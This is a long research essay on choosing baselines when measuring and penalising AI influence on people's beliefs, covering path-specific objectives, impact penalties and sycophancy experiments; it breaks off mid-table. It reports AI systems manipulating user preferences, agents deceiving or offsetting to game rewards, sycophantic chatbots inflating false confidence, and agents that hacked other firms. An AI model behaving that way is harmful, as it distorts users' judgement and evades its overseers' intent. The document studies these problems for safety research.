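A slanted baseline can mislead a researcher. When a developer trains a model against that baseline, the slant can also affect what the model learns to do, and the effect depends on the training goal.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt designed one such goal in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They start from what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is both subtle (a designer would struggle to specify a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate interference could easily do harm). Their examples include people's preferences and political beliefs. Nobody wants to specify which political beliefs a recommender system should encourage, but an ordinary system may learn to change them anyway if that gets more clicks.

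They illustrate their solution with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can only get through by pushing them into a river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person in. Under the path-specific objective, the designer calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent has done. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. It still takes the short path if the person falls in by accident.

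In symbols, let *a* be an action, *Z* the delicate state and *U* the reward. Ordinary training maximises *U*(*a*, *Z_a*), where *Z_a* is the state that the action brings about. A path-specific objective maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z_ā*)

where *ā* is a default action and *Z_ā* is the state that would have followed from it. Farquhar and colleagues call this the "natural" state, and they impute it, meaning that they insert it into the calculation in place of the real one. Since *Z_ā* does not depend on *a*, no action can earn more by changing it. The idea has a predecessor in Taylor's 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah.

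The designer still has to estimate the natural state, and for decisions that unfold over several steps experiments alone cannot reveal it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to approximate it:

- **Policy baseline:** choose a policy that one trusts and simulate how the delicate state would develop if that policy were in charge.
- **State baseline:** write a rule for how the state usually develops, such as "people come to like their favourite topic slightly more each week".
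- **Fixed state:** record the state at the start and pretend that it never changes.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled if the designer can simulate the system well enough, and they advise taking the default action from a trustworthy policy. The other two baselines are rougher substitutes.

For a robot, the obvious default is to do nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes this view, defining a system's influence on someone relative to how that person's preferences would have developed if the system had never acted. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that inaction is not always safe, since a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. An assistant has a related difficulty, because staying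 silent withholds the content as well as the presentation. A developer who wants a reference that still answers the question may use the default style because it is available, but that is not a reason to trust it.

### The incentive goes but the default's slant stays

An assistant is supposed to change what people believe, so treating all of a reader's beliefs as delicate would go too far. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows the problem with two small games. In the first, a weak player can avoid an attack by bluffing that it is strong. When the researchers removed the reward for influencing the opponent, the player learned to be honest. In the second, one player knows a number and earns points only through the other player's guess about it. When the researchers removed the same reward, the informed player learned nothing, because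 influencing the other player was its only way to earn points.

A developer could remove only the effect of presentation from an assistant's score by scoring each reply as if its content had reached the reader in the baseline presentation. This extends the published method, which Farquhar and colleagues tested on simple simulated agents, not on language models. A slanted default would do damage here because every reply would be scored as if it had been presented with that slant.

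Suppose an assistant ends each reply about the supplement with a link either to a shop or to advice on sleep habits, and earns a point if the user clicks. Readers click the shop link with a probability equal to their confidence in the supplement, and they click the advice link 64% of the time. If the developer calculates the reward using the 60% confidence of someone who has read the plain version, the advice link earns more. If the developer uses the 68% confidence of someone who has read the default, the shop link earns more. Neither calculation gives the assistant an incentive to sway readers with enthusiastic wording, because the confidence figure stays the same however it writes. But in the second case, the assistant learns to choose links for readers whom the default has already persuaded. If it then writes plainly, its real readers will be 60% confident, and it will show them the shop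 link when they would have been more likely to click the advice link.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe them he would want to see them all the time. Suppose a system evaluates its choices by Bob's initial preferences, as in the fixed-state method. It leaves him alone if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him the material and would even draw him back in after a spontaneous change of heart. The system need not aim to control Bob's preferences for this to happen, because serving his initial preferences keeps him as he is. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this lock-in, and note that asking Bob again later may not help, because by then he may sincerely request more of the same.

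Another possible objective is based on the preferences people would have developed without the system, an idea partly attributed to Farquhar and colleagues. It avoids freezing people in their initial state, but it doesn't try to help them develop better than they would have on their own, and it can still lead to unwanted influence.

### Side effects

A system can still change people's beliefs after its incentive to do so is removed. Readers might rate a warm assistant more highly for reasons unrelated to how its warmth affects their beliefs about supplements. If the path-specific objective allows rewards for satisfaction, the assistant will still learn to be warm, and readers will become too confident.

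Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that the delicate state must be stable, meaning that behaviour with no motive to change it is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people are influenced in many directions and can think critically, but they stress that stability is a matter of degree and hard to prove.

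In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated recommender systems that choose among ten types of article for ten types of user and earn a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing systems replace the worst. In ordinary training, this process gradually favours systems that make users' tastes more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but left loyalty alone, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

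All three ways of imputing the natural state slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. But preferences kept drifting, because accurate recommendations repeatedly show people the same topics. Even a random recommender, which had no learned incentive to change preferences, caused some drift. The policy baseline in this experiment was itself a random recommender, so the reference that supplied the "natural" preferences was also changing them, though less than the trained systems did.

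Armstrong and Gorman raise a further objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*. They imagine a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and profits when players buy expensive weapons. A new player who loses to someone with a flashy mace comes to overrate maces and buys one. To remove the incentive to inflate players' opinions this way, the designer predicts purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But losing to a mace also teaches the player how to use one. Because this knowledge and the inflated opinion always rise together in the data, the system may attribute the purchases to the knowledge, which the designer left untouched, and go on matching new players with mace owners.

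A developer who imputed readers' confidence in a supplement could make the same mistake by leaving a related variable alone, such as whether the reader asks about dosage. In the comments on the post, a co-author of the original method agreed that a system can influence a variable as a side effect even when the variable has no control incentive. Armstrong replied that the danger is greater, because the system can learn to act exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

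### Penalising departures from the default

Another way to discourage manipulation is to penalise a system for moving people away from the baseline. A slanted default does more harm under this penalty than under a path-specific objective. The penalty rewards the system for keeping the delicate state near the slanted baseline, while a path-specific objective leaves out the system's effect on that state.

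Lindner and colleagues write the general form of such penalties as

reward = task reward − λ × distance from the baseline

where λ sets how much the distance counts. Applied to readers' beliefs, with the default at 68%, this charges the restrained message 6λ and the enthusiastic message 2λ. If the two messages earn the same task reward, the assistant learns to send the more slanted one. A cautious developer might respond by raising λ, which would only make the assistant reproduce the default's slant more faithfully. With the plain version as the baseline, the charges are 2λ and 10λ, and the same penalty works as intended.

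Penalising only increases in belief would help somewhat, because the restrained message would then incur no penalty. But the assistant would still have no reason to go below 68%, and the developer would need to know in advance which way the default leans. Lindner and colleagues note a related problem with penalties that ignore whether a change is good or bad. Such a penalty would discourage a system that runs a chemical plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it discovered how to do so at no cost.

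A penalty can also lead a system to resist changes it didn't cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) found that agents interfere with their surroundings when the baseline is the world's starting state. As *Low impact agency* (2023) explains, other people and natural processes keep changing the world, and the agent can reduce its penalty by reversing those changes.

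Suppose a reader is 68% confident in the supplement, then learns of a large new trial that found no benefit, and the evidence now warrants 40% confidence. If the baseline is still 68%, an assistant with a penalty gains by persuading the reader to return toward that figure, while one with a path-specific objective does not. A developer could reduce this problem by updating the baseline to the confidence readers would have under the default after the new trial, perhaps 48%. The assistant would then no longer gain by restoring the reader's earlier confidence, but it would still aim 8 points too high.

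Such updated baselines can create a different problem, called offsetting. The standard example is an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline. An assistant could similarly learn to correct a reader's overconfidence to earn a reward for accuracy, then add enough reassurance to restore the overconfidence.

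Penalties can work well when the baseline is reasonable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated recommender that was trained to maximise long-term engagement and pushed users' preferences towards a single point. The researchers then added terms that favoured items users would also have liked under their initial preferences, or under the preferences they would have formed with a random recommender. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 on the simulation's scale, but the value of the chosen items, judged by the preferences users would have formed with the random recommender, rose from −1.09 to 4.57. The researchers still warn against relying on initial preferences alone, because the system would then actively try to stop people from changing.

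The penalty in preference training, which keeps a model's replies close to those of the starting model, can also preserve a slant. Shapira and colleagues use a reweighting formula in which two replies with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had before training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same formula in slightly different notation. If the starting model is four times as likely to write a warm reply as a plain one, and raters like both equally, the trained model will keep that ratio. To make the two equally common when the penalty's strength, β, is 1, the plain reply's reward must be about 1.39 higher, which means raters would have to choose it over the warm one 80% of the time.

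*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the fine-tuned model as the near-universal reference for this penalty, and argues that researchers have neglected the question of which model to use. If the example replies used in fine-tuning were warm and confident, raters who have no preference about style will leave that style in place.

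## Do people come away from an unprompted assistant as if it were neutral?

The size of the default's slant was given in the supplement examples, but researchers have to measure it in a real assistant. Two experiments from 2026 seem to have opposite results. In one, people who played a game with an ordinary chatbot became more confident in wrong answers. In the other, people who consulted an ordinary chatbot made more accurate decisions, even though it mostly gave them arguments for what they already planned to do. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compared the chatbot with different things.

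### Guessing a rule from examples

The first experiment adapts a game that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. A player learns that the numbers 2-4-6 follow a hidden rule and proposes other triples to find the rule. Most players guess something narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", and test it with triples that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule is "increasing numbers", so these triples also fit the rule and the players keep their wrong guess.

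Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supply the new triples. Their 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. They then saw a second triple and a third, and guessed and rated again after each. Every participant played with one of five versions of the chatbot:

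- The random version took its triples from a prepared list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed.
- The disconfirming version showed triples that obeyed the rule but broke the participant's guess, such as 2-8-14 for "up by two".
- The confirming version showed triples that obeyed both the rule and the guess.
- The agreeable version praised the participant's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which triples to show.
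- The default version ran the game with no instructions about its manner or its choice of triples.

| Version | Found the rule | Compared with the default | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | +23.6 | 0 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | +8.2 | −15.4 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | +5.9 | −17.7 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +2.5 | −21.1 |
| Default | 5.9% | 0 | −23.6 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default version. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is 13 to 34 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence on the smaller gaps is weaker. The default version's discovery rate was 8 points lower than the disconfirming version's, a difference that is barely significant on a one-sided test. Batista and Griffiths call the default and confirming versions statistically equivalent, but their test treated as negligible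 any gap of up to 11.9 points, twice the default's discovery rate.

Confidence rose most in the groups that learned least. Between the first and third guesses, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming version and by 5.4 with the default, even though about 94% of the default group ended with a wrong rule. Confidence fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming version and by 56.8 with random examples.

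The third column of the table shows how the results would have looked if Batista and Griffiths had used the default as their neutral reference. An instruction to give people confirming examples would have looked harmless, because discovery was 2.5 points higher than with the default. Compared with random examples, the same instruction lowered discovery by 21 points.

### How true examples can mislead

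The triples in this game could mislead people without breaking the rule. Batista and Griffiths explain how with a model of an ideal reasoner, who has no wish to be right and no habit of seeking agreement:

1. The reasoner sees some first evidence, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d*₀).
2. The reasoner picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot.
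3. The chatbot replies with a new example, *d*₁. An unbiased chatbot draws it from the process that really generates the data. A sycophantic one draws it from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the examples one would expect if the guess were right.
4. The reasoner assumes that the example came from the real process and updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's probability by *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

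With an unbiased chatbot, repeating these steps favours whichever hypothesis best matches the real process. With a sycophantic chatbot, the average over all the guesses and examples that might occur is

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

so on average the new example changes nothing. The guess came from the reasoner's own beliefs and the example came from the guess, so the examples arrive exactly as often as the reasoner already expected.

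Suppose only two rules are possible, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers", and the second is true. After seeing 2-4-6, each of 100 reasoners gives the narrow rule a probability of 80%. Every triple goes up by two under the narrow rule, but only one in ten does under the broad rule. Eighty reasoners name the narrow rule, see a triple such as 8-10-12, and become about 98% sure of it (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1)). After a second such triple, they are 99.8% sure. The other twenty name the broad rule. Eighteen of them see a triple that rules out the narrow rule, and two see a triple that goes up by two, which makes them 98% sure of the narrow rule as well. Average confidence in the narrow rule after the first new triple is still 80% (82 × 0.976 / 100). An unbiased chatbot would have shown 90 of the 100 reasoners a triple that ruled out the narrow rule.

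The group has learned nothing, yet most of its members are nearly certain of something false. In the model, a confirming chatbot also does not make people less likely to find the truth than they were before they consulted it. They miss what better evidence would have taught them and gain unearned confidence. The experiment cannot test whether consulting a confirming chatbot makes people less likely to find the truth, because every participant had a chatbot.

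### Examples rather than tone

The default version's outcomes resembled those of the confirming version, which suggests that its slant in this game lay at least partly in which examples it chose. The agreeable version's results give this some support. If praise were what kept people from finding the rule, the agreeable version, which was told to praise them, should have done worst, but its discovery rate was twice the default's. With about 100 people in each group, that difference could be chance, and the instruction to praise may also have changed the triples.

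Flattery may not be the cause either. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may take a request for help as a request to verify the user's guess, or may favour examples that continue the user's line of thought. They also mention the effects of preference training. Language models also look for confirming evidence when testing their own guesses. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had models play rule-discovery games, and the larger the share of tests that fitted a model's own guess, the more likely it was to fail. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures the same habit with Wason's task. An assistant that tests its own guesses this way might well do the same with a user's. If so, training that removed flattery would not remove this part of the slant.

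### What the game leaves open

Dropout rates differed among the five groups. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because contradiction is frustrating. If a similar share of the random group gave no final guess, and all of them would have guessed wrong, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%. That is still four times the default group's rate, so dropout alone cannot explain the main result. The confidence figures are harder to correct because nobody knows how sure the people who left would have been.

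The choice of rule matters more. Most people's guesses after 2-4-6 are special cases of "all even", and people learn least from confirming examples when their guess is a special case of the rule. Had a participant guessed "any three numbers", every triple that fitted both the guess and the rule would have been all even, and a run of them would have hinted at the answer. The game was also short and abstract, with a median time of 5.4 minutes and nothing at stake beyond a payment of $1.10. The chatbot could offer little except triples, whereas an assistant that gives advice can also do arithmetic, explain the problem, or mention something the user has overlooked.

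### Advice on thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested advice of this fuller kind. They took 30 decision problems that other economists had assembled and gave ten to each of 1,510 Americans. Participants decided, for example, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and how much tax a hypothetical person owed. They first indicated which way they were leaning. They then made some of their final choices without a chat, some after talking to a baseline chatbot for about three minutes, and the rest after talking to a more sycophantic one.

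Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half GPT-5.2. The baseline chatbot's prompt asked for a friendly conversation and replies of about two sentences, so it was not strictly uninstructed. The more sycophantic version had the same prompt plus one sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Participants could edit a ready-made opening message that stated their leaning, but about 86% sent it unchanged, so the chatbot nearly always received their leaning at the start of the conversation.

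To measure how one-sided the advice was, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked which of them the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. The baseline chatbot had the 29-point tilt towards the user's leaning mentioned earlier, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the user's side. The more sycophantic version had a 59-point tilt, and 77% of the considerations it raised were on the user's side.

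Conlon and Schwardmann define polarisation as the difference in average choice between people who began by leaning one way and people who began by leaning the other. Without a chat, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations. After a baseline chat, each group had moved about 0.11 towards the other, and the gap was 0.81. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

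The effect was fairly general, with a narrower gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but its size is less certain. In the three tasks that offered only two options, any added randomness in people's choices pulls the groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's stated certainty, the overall effect shrank from 0.22 to 0.14.

A narrower gap does not always mean better judgement. If one person enjoys risk and another hates it, advice that makes their investments more alike may be bad for one of them. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chat reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. This is the best evidence that the advice helped, and it also counts against the idea that the chat merely made people's choices noisier. Extra time to think does not seem to explain the narrowing, since it was no greater in tasks where people took longer.

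### One experiment with two reference points

Conlon and Schwardmann's results look quite different depending on whether one measures them from the baseline chatbot or from no chat.

| Condition | Gap in final choices | Compared with no chat | Compared with the baseline chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 | 0 | +0.22 |
| Baseline chat | 0.81 | −0.22 | 0 |
| More sycophantic chat | 1.00 | −0.03 | +0.18 |

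The more sycophantic chatbot left people's decisions 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the less sycophantic one did, but it had no detectable effect on the gap compared with no chat. Without the no-chat group, the experiment would have shown only the first result. Both results are correct. The first estimates the effect of additional sycophancy on people who are getting advice anyway. The second combines the effect of the sycophancy with that of the information, and the two roughly cancelled.

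Neither comparison isolates the effect of the baseline's own one-sidedness, which would require a chatbot that raised both sides equally. The added instruction made the advice 30 points more one-sided and widened the gap by 0.18. If the relationship is linear, removing the baseline's 29 points would narrow the gap by about the same amount, so even-handed advice would reduce it by nearly 0.4 instead of 0.22. This estimate is rough because the relationship may not be linear and the instruction also made the chatbot more flattering and more agreeable. But across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it worst.

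On this estimate, the baseline's slant cancelled nearly half of the improvement that balanced advice would have produced, yet people still decided better with the chatbot than without it. Whether a default's text is slanted is therefore a separate question from whether it harms judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the slant directly and confirmed it, but found that the chatbot improved people's decisions compared with no advice. Batista and Griffiths found that the default harmed judgement compared with a fair sample of the evidence. These results are compatible because the two experiments compared the default with different alternatives.

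The more sycophantic chatbot did affect people's confidence, even compared with no chat, which their choices alone would not have shown. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how sure they were that the best choice lay on one side of a dividing line, such as sending more than half of the money. The more sycophantic chat pushed the two groups' answers apart by 0.12 standard deviations, while the baseline chat did not. In tasks without a correct answer, it also made people more certain of their choices than the baseline chat did.

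### Other defaults, and other ways of reaching them

Switching to another company's default would probably not remove the slant. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies, using the baseline prompt. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% of the models were less one-sided than the experiment's baseline, and all were less one-sided than the more sycophantic version. Since 2024, newer models have been slightly more one-sided than older ones, but this small trend could be due to chance. These figures cover only each model's first reply. About a quarter of the replies contained no considerations on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted these as perfectly balanced, which makes the models look somewhat more even-handed than their arguments were.

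The same model can also have more than one default. Researchers usually reach a model through its API, the interface for programmers, while most people use the company's chat app, which may add its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two. Gemini 3 Flash validated the user in 74% of replies through the API and about 89% in the app. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 82% and about 93%, while ChatGPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly differed. An experiment that uses the API default may therefore understate how agreeable an assistant is with the public. Conlon and Schwardmann guarded against this by writing their baseline prompt to imitate consumer products and checking it against replies from ChatGPT.

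### Political attitudes

Both experiments mostly avoided subjects that people care about deeply, where a sycophantic default might have more effect. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. In the first of these, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had either no instructions, instructions to validate their views, or instructions to challenge them. A control group chatted with it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and moved on to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

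*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that Rathje and colleagues expected the uninstructed chatbot to make people's attitudes more extreme, but it had no significant effect. The validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, and the challenging one lowered extremity by 2.28. These effects are small, so the study could easily have missed an effect of the uninstructed chatbot that was half the size of the validating one's. The result does rule out the assumption that an uninstructed assistant must affect people as strongly as one told to agree with them.

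Here too, the size of the effect depends on the reference group. Comparing the validating chatbot with the challenging one gives a difference of about 5 points in extremity, roughly twice the effect of either chatbot relative to the control group. Without the control group, researchers could not have told how much of the difference came from validation and how much from challenge.

The third experiment did not include an uninstructed chatbot, but it separated the effects of facts and validation. The validating chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging one only when the chatbots supplied facts. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. In the rule game and the thirty decisions, the selection of material also seemed to matter more than the compliments.

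Participants were poor judges of neutrality. They rated the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Researchers who chose a baseline by asking people which chatbot seemed fair would risk picking one that agreed with the people they asked.

Naveed and Fain also had 200 participants discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with their uninstructed GPT-5.4-mini, the accuracy-first version or one of two sycophantic versions. Participants saw the uninstructed model's replies unedited, whereas in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a second model call first removed affirming language from the "neutral" chatbot's replies.

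When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the default again fell between the extremes, ending up right 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. Participants rated the default 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the accuracy-first version. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default on either measure. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether the accuracy-first version's lower ratings came from its disagreement or its colder tone, because their instructions changed both.

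In Naveed and Fain's study, the four versions of the chatbot changed people's opinions about equally often, in 36% to 39% of discussions. But people became less confident after 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and only 3.6% of those with the default. This difference is suggestive, as each group had only about 50 people. The direct comparison was statistically significant, but the test across all four versions narrowly missed the usual threshold after correction for multiple outcomes. Depending on which version is the baseline, either the accuracy-first version undermines people's confidence or the default protects them from doubts they might have had good reason to feel. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how many people would have become less confident after simply thinking the question over.

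## When is the default style the right thing to compare against?

A slanted default can still be the right baseline. Suppose a developer wants to know how adding an instruction to be more encouraging would affect people who ask its assistant about supplements. Without the instruction, those people would get the default style, so the effect of adding it is the difference between how the encouraging version and the default affect them.

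### The case for the default

Medical researchers likewise test a new drug against the standard treatment because, as Tappin explains, that is typically what patients would otherwise have received. A doctor choosing between two treatments needs to know which works better, and so does a developer choosing between two versions of an assistant.

Comparing against the default also holds the model's knowledge fixed. If researchers compared an encouraging GPT-5.2 with a pharmacist's leaflet, some of the difference might come from facts the pharmacist knew and the model lacked. When two versions of the same model differ only in an instruction, and researchers randomly assign readers to them, any systematic difference must come from the instruction. This is how Conlon and Schwardmann could attribute a wider gap between people's decisions to one added sentence. The same reasoning applies to changes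 in training. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to know what warmth training does to a model, so the original model was the right comparison.

However, an assistant with the same knowledge can still mention different facts when its instructions change. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra sentence also doubled the chatbot's tilt towards arguments on the user's side. Comparing a version with the default therefore measures everything the instruction changes, including which facts the assistant mentions, rather than the effect of presentation alone.

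The default has practical advantages too. Researchers don't have to write it, and others with access to the same model can, at least in principle, reproduce it. It also limits the researcher's influence, because the developer settled its style before the study began. Anyone who writes a neutral version has to decide what neutral means, and a researcher who expects to find manipulation might write an unusually flat one without noticing.

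### Different questions, different comparisons

Tappin argues that no counterfactual (an assumption about what would have happened otherwise) is correct in itself, because different counterfactuals suit different goals. But if the goal is to learn how chatbots affect people and society, Tappin thinks the correct counterfactual is whatever people would have been doing without the chatbot.

One example is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for mental health treatment. After four weeks, its users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders had improved more than those of a control group on a waiting list. Critics objected that waiting for treatment may make people feel worse, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it was. The university's press release also suggested that Therabot rivalled human therapists, which the trial had not tested. But Tappin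 does not dismiss the waiting list as a comparison, because therapists are scarce and some patients would have waited for months.

In another experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 and talking to the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. So GPT-3 reduced loneliness compared with YouTube but made no clear difference compared with the stranger.

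Tappin's argument supports comparing against the default style only for people who would be using the assistant anyway. In most of these examples, the alternative to a chatbot is something else. A clinic about to offer patients an assistant for the first time should compare it with what they do now, which may be searching the web or asking a nurse. As adoption spreads, more people will already be using assistants. Tappin notes that adoption also changes the other options, since the friend you would have called may be busy with a chatbot. The default could therefore become the right comparison for more decisions while remaining just as slanted.

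A good reason for using the default does not make it neutral. In the earlier example where the evidence warranted 60% confidence, the restrained message scored negatively against the default. That score does not show that the message makes readers too doubtful, and the developer should probably prefer it to the default. The medical analogy has the same limit, since a new drug that matches an ineffective standard treatment is also ineffective.

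Comparing each update only with the current default can also hide a gradual change. Suppose an assistant's first default leaves readers 60% confident in a claim, which is the level the evidence warrants, and the developer rejects any update that raises their confidence by more than 5 points. Four updates that add 3 points each would all pass, and readers would end up at 72%. The developer could catch this drift by also comparing every update with the first version, although that would not show whether the first version was neutral.

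### The decision a person would not otherwise have taken

European law makes a comparison of this kind part of the definition of a prohibited practice. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

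- Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading to one "that they would not have otherwise taken".
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

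The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists a fifth condition, a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

As Tappin observed, neither the article nor the guidelines define "otherwise". But the European Commission describes the alternative in passing in at least three ways. When discussing manipulative techniques, it refers to decisions that people would not normally have made without them. When discussing deception, it refers to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the AI system or its deceptive content. When distinguishing manipulation from lawful persuasion, it refers to decisions people might not have made if they were "fully aware of the influences at play".

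These alternatives can lead to different verdicts. Take a reader who responds to the Lunarel replies as the average reader did and buys the supplement if at least 50% confident that it works. The warm reply leaves this reader at 66%, so they buy. The plain reply would have left them at 52% and they would still have bought, so removing the flattering technique changes nothing. Without any reply they would have been at 45% and kept their money, so removing the conversation does change the decision. What they would have done had they known that training favours flattery is anyone's guess, and finding out would take another experiment. (Few supplements would cause enough harm for the ban to apply, but the same problem would arise with a dangerous product.)

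The main example in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) compares talking to a chatbot with not talking to it at all. A man died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, and his widow said he would still be alive without them. That is a natural way to describe a tragedy, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the chatbot's manner from the effect of the rest of the conversation.

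The default style could serve as the legal alternative in some cases. If a company instructs an assistant to exploit lonely customers, the assistant without that instruction is a reasonable stand-in for the same product without the technique. But the default cannot be the reference when the technique came from training, because a regulator would be comparing the default with itself and would never find a violation. The European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, whether or not its provider intended this.

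Most slant in a default style would fall well outside the ban. The Commission excludes minor influence, and it excludes incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

The Commission recommends taking inspiration from EU consumer law. Under that law, accurate information can mislead people through the way it is presented, and authorities only have to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that a particular percentage of people changed their minds. A court could therefore find a violation without an experiment, but it would then have to imagine the effect of the alternative presentation instead of measuring it.

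The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer is also a poor standard when an assistant adapts to each user. A sycophantic default that pushes believers and doubters in opposite directions may have no effect on average. The guidelines partly address this by letting authorities consider specific individuals when the average perspective is inadequate.

The guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025). By mid-2026, Tappin knew of no major enforcement case. The first enforcement test of the Act's rules came that October, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin,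 2026) reports that the case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other firms, not persuasion, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers it.

More recent guidance has also dealt with other matters. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The bans began to apply on December 2, and draft guidelines announced in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explain them and complement the existing text. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) found that uncertainty about what counts as manipulation limits the use of Article 5 against AI companions. No authority appears to have had to decide yet what "otherwise" means.

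### Which default?

Even when the default style is the right comparison, a model may have several defaults. Klem and Peters found in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that consumer apps and API defaults differ in how often they validate users and in other ways.

Klem and Peters took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post. GPT-4o judged whether each model's reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or guidance, or accepted the writer's framing. For a fourth measure, moral sycophancy, they took another 1,000 conflicts, presented each one from both sides, and asked only for a verdict. A model counted as sycophantic if it cleared the narrator in both versions. They submitted each prompt once through the API with default settings and three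 times through the app, in a new conversation each time.

| Model (API → app) | Validates | Softens criticism | Accepts framing | Clears both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
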